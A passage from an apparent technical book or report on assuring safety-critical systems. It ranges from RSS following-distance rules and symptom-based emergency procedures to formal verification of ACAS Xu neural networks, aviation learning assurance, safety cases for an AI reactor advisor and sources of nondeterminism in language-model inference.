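The trip point depends on chemistry, which the owner can measure in advance, but a car's safe following distance also depends on what another driver does. Listing roads and weather in the operating domain doesn't specify how other drivers will behave. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a proposal by WMG, a University of Warwick research group, to correct guidance on the UN's rules for automated driving because the operating domain does not define traffic behaviour. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). A controller can check a distance, but it can't check whether its own driving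 meets that requirement.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which develops driving technology and had an interest in the industry adopting its model. They argued that no car can always avoid accidents, since a car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it. RSS instead aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, provided other road users behave within stated assumptions.

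The simplest RSS rule is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case, the lead car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The minimum gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if this comes out negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the lead car | To be calculated |
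| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| v_f | Speed of the lead car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Least braking that the rear car will apply after responding | 4 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking assumed of the lead car | 8 m/s² |

During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s, and it then needs 55.1 m to stop. The lead car stops in 25 m, so the gap has to be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. As with the trip point, most of this distance allows for what happens while the protection takes effect. The formula doesn't include measurement error, so if the rear car's sensors could overstate the gap by 2 m, the car would have to keep a measured gap of about 42 m.

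RSS also specifies what to do when the gap becomes too small. The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the lead car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. When several cars are nearby, the controller calculates the acceleration each one allows and obeys the strictest limit. For two cars approaching each other in one lane, the gap has to cover both stopping distances, which total about 131 m if both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and brake at 4 m/s². *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses formal verification to check RSS rules for both directions of travel.

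The required gap depends heavily on how hard the lead car might brake. The table changes only that assumption.

| Hardest braking assumed of the lead car | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 40 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| No limit | 65 m |

With no limit on how hard the car ahead is assumed to brake, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would not allow a normal flow of traffic. If each car is 5 m long, a lane at 72 km/h can carry about 1,590 cars an hour with 40 m gaps, but only about 1,020 with 65 m gaps. However, a 40 m gap can be too short. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 23 km/h, unless the rear car brakes harder than the rule requires.

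They argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. This seems right, since a manufacturer that chose its own values could let its cars follow more closely and put the people in front at greater risk. The values could also vary with conditions such as ice, but the car would then have to know how slippery the road was before it needed to brake, which would be difficult.

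### How limits go wrong

Some limits fail because they leave out a situation. The Mars Polar Lander was supposed to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors on its legs detected the landing. The *STPA Handbook* explains that unfolding the legs also produced false signals. This was normal, but the software requirements did not mention it, possibly because the software was not supposed to be running yet. The software engineers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* points out that the legs and the software both worked as specified, so making either more reliable would not have saved the spacecraft.

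Other limits depend on something that no instrument measures directly. Thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after it touches down, are dangerous in the air, so software prevents pilots from using them until the aircraft is on the ground. The software infers this from signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed. In one accident that Leveson describes, the wheels slid on a very wet runway, the software kept the reversers locked, and the aircraft ran off the end. In Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown in a crosswind failed to activate the weight switches on a Tupolev. Its pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner, but without the reversers this accelerated the aircraft forwards, and it eventually hit an embankment. Limits of this kind need testing in cases where the signs don't match the real condition.

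A fallback can also fail because its designers assumed that the surroundings would stand still. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ship's movement triggered the device, and the ferries could not unload until tow trucks arrived. A self-driving car's usual fallback is to stop, which can be dangerous on a railway crossing or just beyond a bend. In April 2026, SAE International proposed changing the reporting requirements in the draft UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). SAE noted that the draft did not require a report when a vehicle reached its fallback state in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place to stop.

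Two sensible limits can also conflict. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of train doors, which must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. The reactor has a similar conflict if the trip is inactive while workers load the vessel, because a reaction could start during loading. The owner could resolve it by locking the hatch whenever the vessel is warm enough for the ingredients to react.

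Operating records can reveal some of these mistakes before they cause an accident. AIChE advises staff to tell management whenever a critical safety parameter goes beyond its limit, so that someone can investigate. After each cooling failure at the reactor, the owner can check the assumed heating rate. If the records showed a batch heating at 4 °C a minute, the owner would have to lower the trip point to 88 °C.

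### Responding to symptoms instead of diagnosed causes

Analysts will never list every cause of an accident, but they can write procedures that work without a complete list. The nuclear industry moved towards such procedures after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, and the reactor was losing cooling water. The operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the cooling system's pressure, and believed there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, mechanical malfunctions started the accident and human errors made it much worse. Leveson includes it among the accidents that happened because operators followed the instructions from their training. Both accounts can be true, because it is a mistake to follow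 an instruction that doesn't fit the situation.

Procedures at the time were written for specific events. Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident to know which steps to take. Even a correct diagnosis helped little if the equipment the procedure called for was unavailable. An event nobody had anticipated would have had no procedure.

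Eisenhut, the director of licensing at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sent plant owners a letter with new requirements, including better emergency procedures. According to *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, the approaches developed after the accident focused on symptoms or on a small number of critical safety functions. Cooling the reactor's core is one such function. If the core is overheating, operators can work to restore cooling with whatever equipment they have, before they know the cause.

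The reactor's owner could write procedures in either way. Procedures keyed to events might tell the operator to start the spare pump if the cooling pump has stopped, and to open the bypass if the cooling valve has jammed. A procedure keyed to symptoms would have two steps:

1. If the thermometer reads 93 °C, release the quench.
2. If the reading is still rising 5 minutes later, vent the vessel by hand and evacuate the building.

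Suppose a supplier puts the wrong label on a drum, and its contents make the batch produce more heat than the cooling can remove. The pump and the valve are both working, so neither event procedure applies, and the operator may lose several minutes looking for a fault. The symptom procedure still works, because the temperature can't get from 80 °C to 110 °C without passing 93 °C, whatever the cause, and the quench stops the reaction without anyone having to identify the drum. The owner therefore needs a complete list only of the physical routes to the harm, which is much shorter than a complete list of causes.

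This works only for causes that stay within the assumptions used to set the trip point. If the mislabelled ingredient made the batch heat up at 6 °C a minute, the quench would act too late. The harm must also produce the symptom being measured. A leak of toxic gas from a cold pipe would not affect the thermometer, so it would need a gas detector and its own procedure.

Different accidents can also look alike, a concern that *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* raises about concentrating on a few safety functions. A fire outside the vessel, for example, could heat the contents to 93 °C just as a runaway reaction would. The cold liquid would help for a while, but the fire would keep heating the vessel until someone put it out. Diagnosis therefore still matters, but some of it can wait. In the order that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes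 for nuclear plants, protection systems act automatically at predetermined limits, and operators then confirm that the systems have worked, diagnose the situation and choose a procedure for making the plant safe in the long term. At the reactor, the agent could help with the diagnosis after the quench had been released, when a wrong suggestion would be less dangerous and the operator would have more time to check it.

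## Verifying a bounded system, including a neural network with one fixed task

The reactor's owner needs evidence that the trip will open the quench valve at its set point of 93 °C in all but one in 200 demands. The trip can fail because of a worn-out part or a design mistake, such as a wrong line of code. Engineers have had methods for dealing with both problems for decades. Verifying a small neural network with one fixed task requires additional methods, which have improved greatly since 2017.

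### Checking the trip's software

Suppose a small computer reads the thermometer and controls the quench valve. Its developers link each written requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, and then follow the links backwards. A requirement without code, such as "keep the valve open until the tank is empty", is something the programmers forgot. Code without a requirement may be a leftover, like the hidden maintenance mode that Ladkin and Littlewood warned about. This tracing proves only that the links exist, so a reviewer still has to judge whether the code meets each requirement.

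Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. The strictest form in common use is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires it where a software failure could be catastrophic. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, the trip should open the valve if the hatch is shut and either the reading is at least 93 °C or the thermometer wire is broken. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

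| Test | Reading at least 93 °C? | Wire broken? | Hatch shut? | Valve opens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the temperature, tests 2 and 3 only in the wire, and tests 1 and 4 only in the hatch, and the outcome changes each time. If a programmer had written "and" instead of "or", test 1 would leave the valve shut and expose the mistake. But if the programmer had typed 98 instead of 93, the software could still pass all four tests if they used readings of 80 °C and 105 °C. Coverage also can't reveal a missing condition, because it only measures how well the tests exercise the code that exists.

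Correct software can still act too late. Worst-case timing analysis calculates how long the slowest possible path through the program would take, since ordinary tests may never follow that path. For example, the computer might normally check the thermometer every second but pause for much longer when its log is full. Modern processors make this analysis difficult because the same instruction takes far longer when its data is not in the processor's fast memory. A generous estimate is enough for the reactor, which has minutes to spare, but a flight control computer that has to respond within hundredths of a second needs a much tighter one.

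Static analysis examines the code without running it and tracks the range of values that each variable could take. Suppose the software calculates the heating rate by dividing the change in temperature by the time between two readings. If the analysis shows that this time is always at least one second, it proves that this calculation can never crash the program by dividing by zero. In a sound analysis, the ranges include every possible value, so it misses no error of the kind it covers. They also include some values that can never occur, so the analysis raises some false alarms that engineers have to check by hand. Static analysis typically proves the absence of crashes and similar errors, but not that the valve opens at the right temperature.

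Model checking can test requirements about the order of events. The engineers describe the system as a set of states, and a program explores every state the system can reach. Suppose they require the valve to stay open until the tank is empty, but the software shuts it whenever the reading drops below 93 °C. The model checker would return a sequence that breaks the requirement: the reading reaches 93 °C, the valve opens, the cold liquid lowers the reading to 92 °C, and the valve shuts with liquid still in the tank. The number of states can double with every yes-or-no variable, so 30 such variables allow about a billion states. Engineers therefore often check a simplified model, and the result applies to the real software only if the simplification left out nothing that affects the requirement.

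Theorem proving has no such limit on the number of states. Someone writes a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, and a small program called a kernel checks every step. Writing the proof takes a lot of labour. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that language models suit this work because the kernel rejects incorrect proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that proposed them. It reports that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, though they needed a lot of computing power. This is a promising way to use judgement-optimised AI in a safety-critical operation, since the AI helps produce the evidence for a bounded system but has no part in running it. However, the kernel does not check whether the theorem is the one the owner needed.

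### A driverless metro line

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 without drivers. Its developers wrote the safety-critical software using the B method. In this method, engineers specify in mathematical notation what a program must do, then turn the specification into code in small steps, proving each step correct. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method, reported that the project produced 86,000 lines of code and 27,800 proofs. Software found most of the proofs automatically, but people had to help with about 8% of them, which took around seven person-months. The developers reported no bugs in the proven code during later testing or the first years of service.

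The proofs covered functions such as emergency braking and showed that the code matched its mathematical specification, but not that the specification was right. Engineers had translated it by hand from requirements in ordinary language, so they still needed to review and test the whole system. The B method also does not address timing or computer faults. The designers handled computer faults separately, by encoding the data so that a processor error would produce an invalid code and stop the train.

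A clean record on one metro line is weak evidence about very rare failures. But the line does show that a company can prove a large program correct at a tolerable cost when the task is fixed and people can specify it exactly. The reactor's trip software is much smaller, so proving it correct should be quite feasible.

### The trip's hardware

Proofs about software do not prevent hardware faults such as a rusted valve. Suppose the thermometer, computer and quench valve together have one dangerous undetected failure per million hours. A failure is dangerous if the trip would not act in an emergency, and undetected if no alarm reveals it. A technician tests the whole trip once a year, every 8,760 hours, and repairs anything that has failed.

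Immediately after the test, the chance that the trip has failed is zero. It then rises steadily and reaches about 0.0088 just before the next test. The cooling is equally likely to fail at any time of year, so the owner needs the average:

average probability of failure on demand = failure rate × test interval / 2

= 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044

This is inside the limit of 0.005. Testing every two years instead would double the figure to 0.0088, which is too high.

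The calculation assumes that the yearly test finds every fault. If the technician only feeds a false temperature signal into the computer and checks that the valve receives the command, the test will miss a blocked pipe below the tank. Suppose the test misses one in ten dangerous faults, and these remain until the owner replaces the equipment after ten years. The missed faults then contribute another 0.0044 on average, and the total rises to 0.0083. This trip can't meet its target without a test that releases liquid, even though such a test is more trouble.

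The hardware uses 0.0044 of the allowance, which leaves only about 0.0006 for mistakes in the software and the rest of the design. Simulated tests on new equipment do not reveal wear, so they have to show that the design meets this smaller figure. That takes about 4,800 simulated events without a failure, or 800 hours, compared with 598 events if the hardware never wore out. Testing the hardware twice a year would halve its share to 0.0022 and cut the number of simulated events to about 1,070. Alternatively, the owner could prove that the software is correct and rely less on simulation.

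### How the ACAS X table works

The conventional methods are much less useful when a neural network makes the decision. Engineers can't trace requirements to parts of the network, because no single number inside it corresponds to a requirement. Structural coverage is nearly meaningless, because the program that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and one test may execute every line of it. Running time, however, is still easy to bound. For example, each of the small collision-avoidance networks in ACAS Xu performs the same 13,000 or so multiplications whatever its inputs.

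ACAS Xu is the drone version of ACAS X, a family of systems designed as successors to TCAS, the system involved at Überlingen. TCAS uses hand-written rules. *Reluplex* explains that the ACAS X developers instead treat each encounter as an optimisation problem, in which a computer looks for the advisories that best reduce collision risk while limiting unnecessary alerts.

The calculation assigns a penalty to each bad outcome. In an invented example, the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 10 for an alert. If staying on course carries a 3% chance of collision, its expected penalty is 30 points. If turning reduces the chance to 0.2%, its expected penalty is 12 points, with 2 for the remaining risk and 10 for the alert, so the system should advise a turn. If the chances were 0.5% and 0.1%, the expected penalty would be 5 points for staying on course and 11 for turning, so the system should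 not issue an alert.

The chance of collision depends on what both aircraft do next, so the computer works backwards. It starts at the moment when the aircraft are closest, scores every situation there, and uses those scores to calculate the scores for a moment earlier. This produces a table that scores each advisory in each situation. The aircraft's sensors are imperfect, so in flight the system averages the scores over the situations it could plausibly be in.

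Researchers compressed the drone version's table into a single neural network to save memory, and later switched to 45 smaller networks to make each answer faster. The networks can sometimes do better than the table because it stores only separate points, while they give a smooth range of answers between those points. Unlike most learned systems, the networks can be checked against a reference answer from the table for any stored situation. Situations between the stored points still need a proof.

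### Searching a network for a counterexample

*Reluplex* checks a property of a neural network by searching for an input that violates it. Suppose the property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead. The program searches for an input with an aircraft straight ahead that produces that advisory. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network on it. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every input with an aircraft straight ahead.

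Each ACAS Xu network has 300 internal units in six layers. A unit, called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, then passes on the total if it is positive or outputs zero if it is negative. If the program already had a list of which units pass on a value and which output zero, the search would be a standard problem with linear equations. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so trying them all is impossible.

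*Reluplex* adapts the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving such equations. It starts with a trial solution in which some units break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases, and considers each separately, only after repairing that unit five times. In the tests, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 internal units. The table gives some of the properties that the researchers checked and the total computing time, excluding runs that did not finish.

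| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
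| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | Did not finish |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

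The researchers decided that the 35 refutations of the second property were acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may keep advising it even when the other aircraft is far away. The last refutation showed a real disagreement between the network and the table, which simulations had also found, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

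They also checked whether small changes to the inputs could change the advisory for one network in five situations. In one situation, proving that the advisory would stay the same took 6 seconds for the smallest change and about 4 hours for one ten times larger. They could prove this kind of stability for all situations at once only on small networks.

### Proving a property by calculating bounds

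Most newer tools calculate a range of values for each unit instead of searching for one input at a time. A network with two units is enough to show how this works. Let x be the reactor's temperature minus 80 °C. The first unit outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The second outputs −x if x is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, which gives the size of the deviation from 80 °C.

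Suppose x is between −10 and 10, and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 12. Each of the two units outputs between 0 and 10, so the simplest calculation gives a total of at most 20. The property is true, but this bound is too loose to prove it because the calculation doesn't account for the two units being unable to both output 10 for the same x.

One remedy is to split the range at zero. If x is between −10 and 0, the first unit outputs zero and the second at most 10, so the total is at most 10. If x is between 0 and 10, the second unit outputs zero and the first at most 10, so the total is again at most 10. Together, the two cases prove the property. But a large network may need an enormous number of splits.

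The other remedy is to keep x in the formula. For inputs between −10 and 10, a straight line that rises from 0 to 10 is never below a ReLU's output. The first unit's output is therefore at most (x + 10)/2, and the second's is at most (−x + 10)/2. When the program adds these, the x's cancel:

(x + 10)/2 + (−x + 10)/2 = 10

This proves the property without any splitting. In larger networks, such lines are usually somewhat loose, so the best tools tighten them and split only where necessary. Graphics processors can do these calculations for thousands of cases at once.

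### The 2026 competition

An annual competition tests these tools on the same problems and comparable hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, won the latest round and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

Current tools can solve the ACAS Xu problems quickly. The competition used the ten properties from *Reluplex* and checked four of them on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled every problem, proving 139 and refuting 47. *Reluplex* had needed an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved the first property, whereas α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds, partly because it used a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN also found a counterexample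 in less than half a second to the property about strong turns, on which *Reluplex* had run out of time. The competition also showed that both properties about an aircraft directly ahead fail on the three networks that the *Reluplex* tests had left out.

Another bounded learned component comes from aircraft maintenance, where Collins Aerospace supplied networks that use up to 800 sensor values to estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. The properties to be verified included robustness to sensor errors and the requirement that the estimate move in the right direction when the sensor values shift. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, proving the property in 45 and refuting it in 17.

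The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties that the organisers set for it. However, each property concerned small changes to the pixels of one particular photograph, so none could establish that a network recognises pedestrians. For the networks that read traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN refuted 36. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can prove something useful about it.

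Verification tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one answer that the judges counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample; α,β-CROWN gave one. The judges can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but they can't easily confirm that none exists. For example, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of a set of small image networks, while α,β-CROWN reported only 123. Since nobody produced a counterexample, ACT got full marks, even though it had given ten wrong answers elsewhere. An owner who relies on such proofs should at least run two independently written tools.

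Many tools treat arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, and the result can depend on the order in which it adds. A proof with a very small margin might therefore not hold on the aircraft's computer. *Reluplex* does not guarantee its results against rounding errors.

A better solution would be for the tools to produce proofs that a simple program can check, as theorem provers do. Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would also make it safer to use AI to write the tools, which some developers already do. Vibecheck, which came second, was built over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and gave no wrong answers in the main track.

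### Why language models remain out of reach

One set of problems in the competition used image classifiers built as transformers, the same basic design as language models. Their developers had shrunk them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters to make verification easier. Size is only part of the difficulty. GPT-2, an early language model, has 124 million parameters in its most studied version, slightly fewer than VGG16. But a transformer repeatedly multiplies uncertain quantities by each other, which makes the bounds widen quickly from layer to layer. Replacing a word with a synonym can also change the numbers inside the model much more than slightly changing a few pixels would.

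Researchers have so far proved properties of parts of GPT-2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculated guaranteed bounds for how the first two layers direct attention between words, using five sample texts. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the simplified networks that researchers substitute for parts of a language model to make it easier to interpret. They proved limits on how far the substitute can differ from the original at a single layer when synonyms replace words in the text. The limits were much looser in later layers, and the tools could not yet handle the whole model. Ladner and Althoff also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. Many useful stability properties would therefore be false for this model, so even better tools could not prove them.

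It is also hard to state which inputs the proof should cover. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 pieces. Inequalities describe aircraft positions compactly, and a proof about texts needs a similarly compact description, such as "all messages in this fixed format". But "all log entries that mention a smell" has no such description.

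*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. That seems plausible given how quickly the ACAS Xu problems became easy. Such a proof might show that the reactor's agent never requests a feed rate above the limit, but a simple controller can already enforce that limit. Proving that the agent diagnoses alarms correctly would require an exact definition of a correct diagnosis, which nobody has.

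### Learning assurance in aviation

Proving properties of a network, even a small one, does not fully establish that it is safe. The properties may cover only part of what the network does, and most networks have no table of reference answers to check their outputs against. European aviation regulators therefore want evidence about how the developers produced the network, an approach they call learning assurance.

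For a network that estimates the remaining life of an engine part, the developers would first define the operating domain, including the engine types and temperatures. They would then show that the training data cover this domain and are correctly labelled, and keep separate data for testing. After training, they would check that the network performs well enough throughout the domain, using formal verification where possible. Finally, they would repeat the checks on the version that runs on the aircraft, because converting a network for a small computer can change its outputs. This process makes mistakes less likely and easier to find but, like the development methods in IEC 61508, does not by itself establish a failure rate.

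In Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA intends them to support AI first in the aviation fields that the Act identifies and later in others, and says they should maintain the current level of safety.

The industry is writing a more detailed standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, calls ED-324. The two organisations set up their joint committee in 2019. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE announced in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December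 2026. Supporting information and example uses should follow by the end of June 2027.

EUROCAE also plans a separate report, due in June 2027, on gaps in the standard's treatment of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method used to train the agents at the Fadhili gas plant. A supplier can't yet claim to comply with the finished standard, and one whose system used reinforcement learning may have to wait longer for guidance. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on research that ended in 2024, finds great potential in uses such as collision avoidance but also uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence. In the meantime, a manufacturer has to agree with the regulator, case by case, on what evidence is enough.

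### Wrong specifications, wrong models and faulty sensors

A system can be dangerous even if the proof of its safety is valid, because the proof assumes, among other things, that the specification is right. If the reactor's owner adopted the recipe that runs away at 95 °C, a proof that the valve opens at 93 °C would still be correct, but the quench would act too late. The metro's developers faced the same risk when they translated their requirements into mathematics.

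A specification can also be too strict, as when the researchers accepted 35 networks that broke one of the ACAS Xu properties. If engineers get used to explaining refutations away, they may eventually dismiss one that matters. It helps to write down the reason for each exception and have someone outside the team review it.

A proof also depends on a model of the world. The *Reluplex* properties concern one advisory at a time, so they could not reveal the failures that the 2022 analysis found over a series of advisories. Even the original table is optimal only for the assumed costs and aircraft behaviour. If pilots respond more slowly than assumed, the best advisory in the table may come too late. At the reactor, the equivalent assumption is that a batch heats up by no more than 3 °C a minute.

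Finally, proofs about a decision usually assume that its inputs are true. Engineers can allow for a known sensor error by proving the property for a wider region. If a drone's distance sensor can be wrong by 100 metres, they can extend the region by 100 metres in each direction. No such margin is enough for a sensor stuck at its last value. If residue on the reactor's thermometer holds the reading at 85 °C while the contents reach 100 °C, the software will keep the quench valve shut, even if its proof is flawless. The owner could add a different kind of sensor, such as a pressure gauge, and have the trip treat a large disagreement between the two as an emergency.

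## Testing a system built for judgement

Nobody can prove that the reactor's agent will diagnose alarms correctly, so the owner has to test how well it does. Engineers usually combine scenario tests, simulation, repeated runs, disturbed inputs, expert review and supervised service. They gather the results in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

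### From test results to a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough for evidence to refute. For example, the owner might claim that the agent's advice will mislead the operator about an overheating reactor in fewer than one alarm flood in 100. The owner then divides this into smaller claims, such as that the agent usually names the right cause, and that the operator can catch a wrong one by checking the reading the agent suggests. The table shows how each method could support these claims.

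| Method at the reactor | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests: the agent diagnoses 300 recorded alarm floods | How often it is right about known kinds of event | The model may have learned the answers from published reports |
| Simulation: the agent works with a computer model of the plant | What its advice leads to, even in events too dangerous to stage | The simulator contains only the faults its builders thought of |
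| Repeated runs: the agent gets the same flood ten times | Whether one success was luck | An agent can be wrong in the same way every time |
| Disturbed inputs: testers reword the log or disconnect a sensor | Whether small changes alter the diagnosis | The plant may produce disturbances that the testers did not try |
| Expert review: experienced operators grade the explanations | Mistakes that an automatic score would miss | A fluent explanation can make a wrong diagnosis convincing |
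| Supervised service: the agent advises on the real plant | How it copes with real events | Dangerous events are rare, and operators may correct mistakes without recording them |

A safety case can also fail because the people preparing it are already convinced of the conclusion. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that those who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety cases is meant to prevent this by requiring assessors to look for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. One defeater at the reactor would be that all 300 recorded floods happened before the plant replaced its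 cooling pump.

### Recorded scenarios and simulated plants

Suppose the agent names the right cause in 270 of the 300 recorded floods, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 93%. The owner should care more about what the 30 mistakes were. The agent might still be useful if it confused two neighbouring level sensors in all of them. But if it reported in five cases that a stopped cooling pump was running, it would have given dangerous advice in 1.7% of floods, and the claim of fewer than one in 100 would hold only if the operator caught some of those mistakes.

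Famous accidents make poor test cases. A language model has probably learned from many accounts of Three Mile Island, so a scenario copied from that accident would test memory as much as diagnosis. Testers can make new cases by changing the order of the alarms, renaming the instruments and combining faults that have not occurred together.

Unlike a real reactor, a recorded scenario also stands still while the agent works. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes the model as a slow supervisor that adjusts the goals of a fast conventional controller. Its response time then has the same effect as a sensor delay. If the agent needs a minute to answer and the batch heats at 3 °C a minute, its advice is for a reactor 3 °C cooler than the real one. A failed call to the model leaves the old set-point in force, and a made-up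 answer disturbs the process. Only a test in which the simulated plant keeps running while the agent works will reveal these effects.

Du and Chan outline how engineers could show that such a system stays under control. If the conventional loop can tolerate disturbances up to some size, and the model's errors stay below that size, the whole system should remain stable. They present this as a template rather than a theorem, and call the widespread lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem.

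A simulator can reveal only the failures that someone thought to simulate. The Swedish kiln trial's designers included a slowly drifting moisture sensor, and the trial found that the AI agents missed it. If the designers had simulated only sudden sensor failures, the agents might have looked much better.

### Why identical prompts can produce different answers

One successful test is weaker evidence of reliability for a language model than for a thermometer trip, because the model may answer the same input differently next time. Some of this variation is deliberate. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually chooses among the likely ones at random. Setting a control called the temperature to zero makes the software choose the most probable token every time, but the answers often still vary.

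Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the open model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to tell the researchers about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 said that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and eight said New York City, and they differed further after that.

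These differences come from rounding, which can make a total depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives zero, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests from several users in a batch, and its software may add in a different order when the batch is larger, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The change in order usually doesn't affect the answer, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher, and every later token then builds on that choice.

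*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect a model's output. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Small early differences could lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect accuracy.

Engineers can remove the variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change also slows the software. A test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, while LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with later software.

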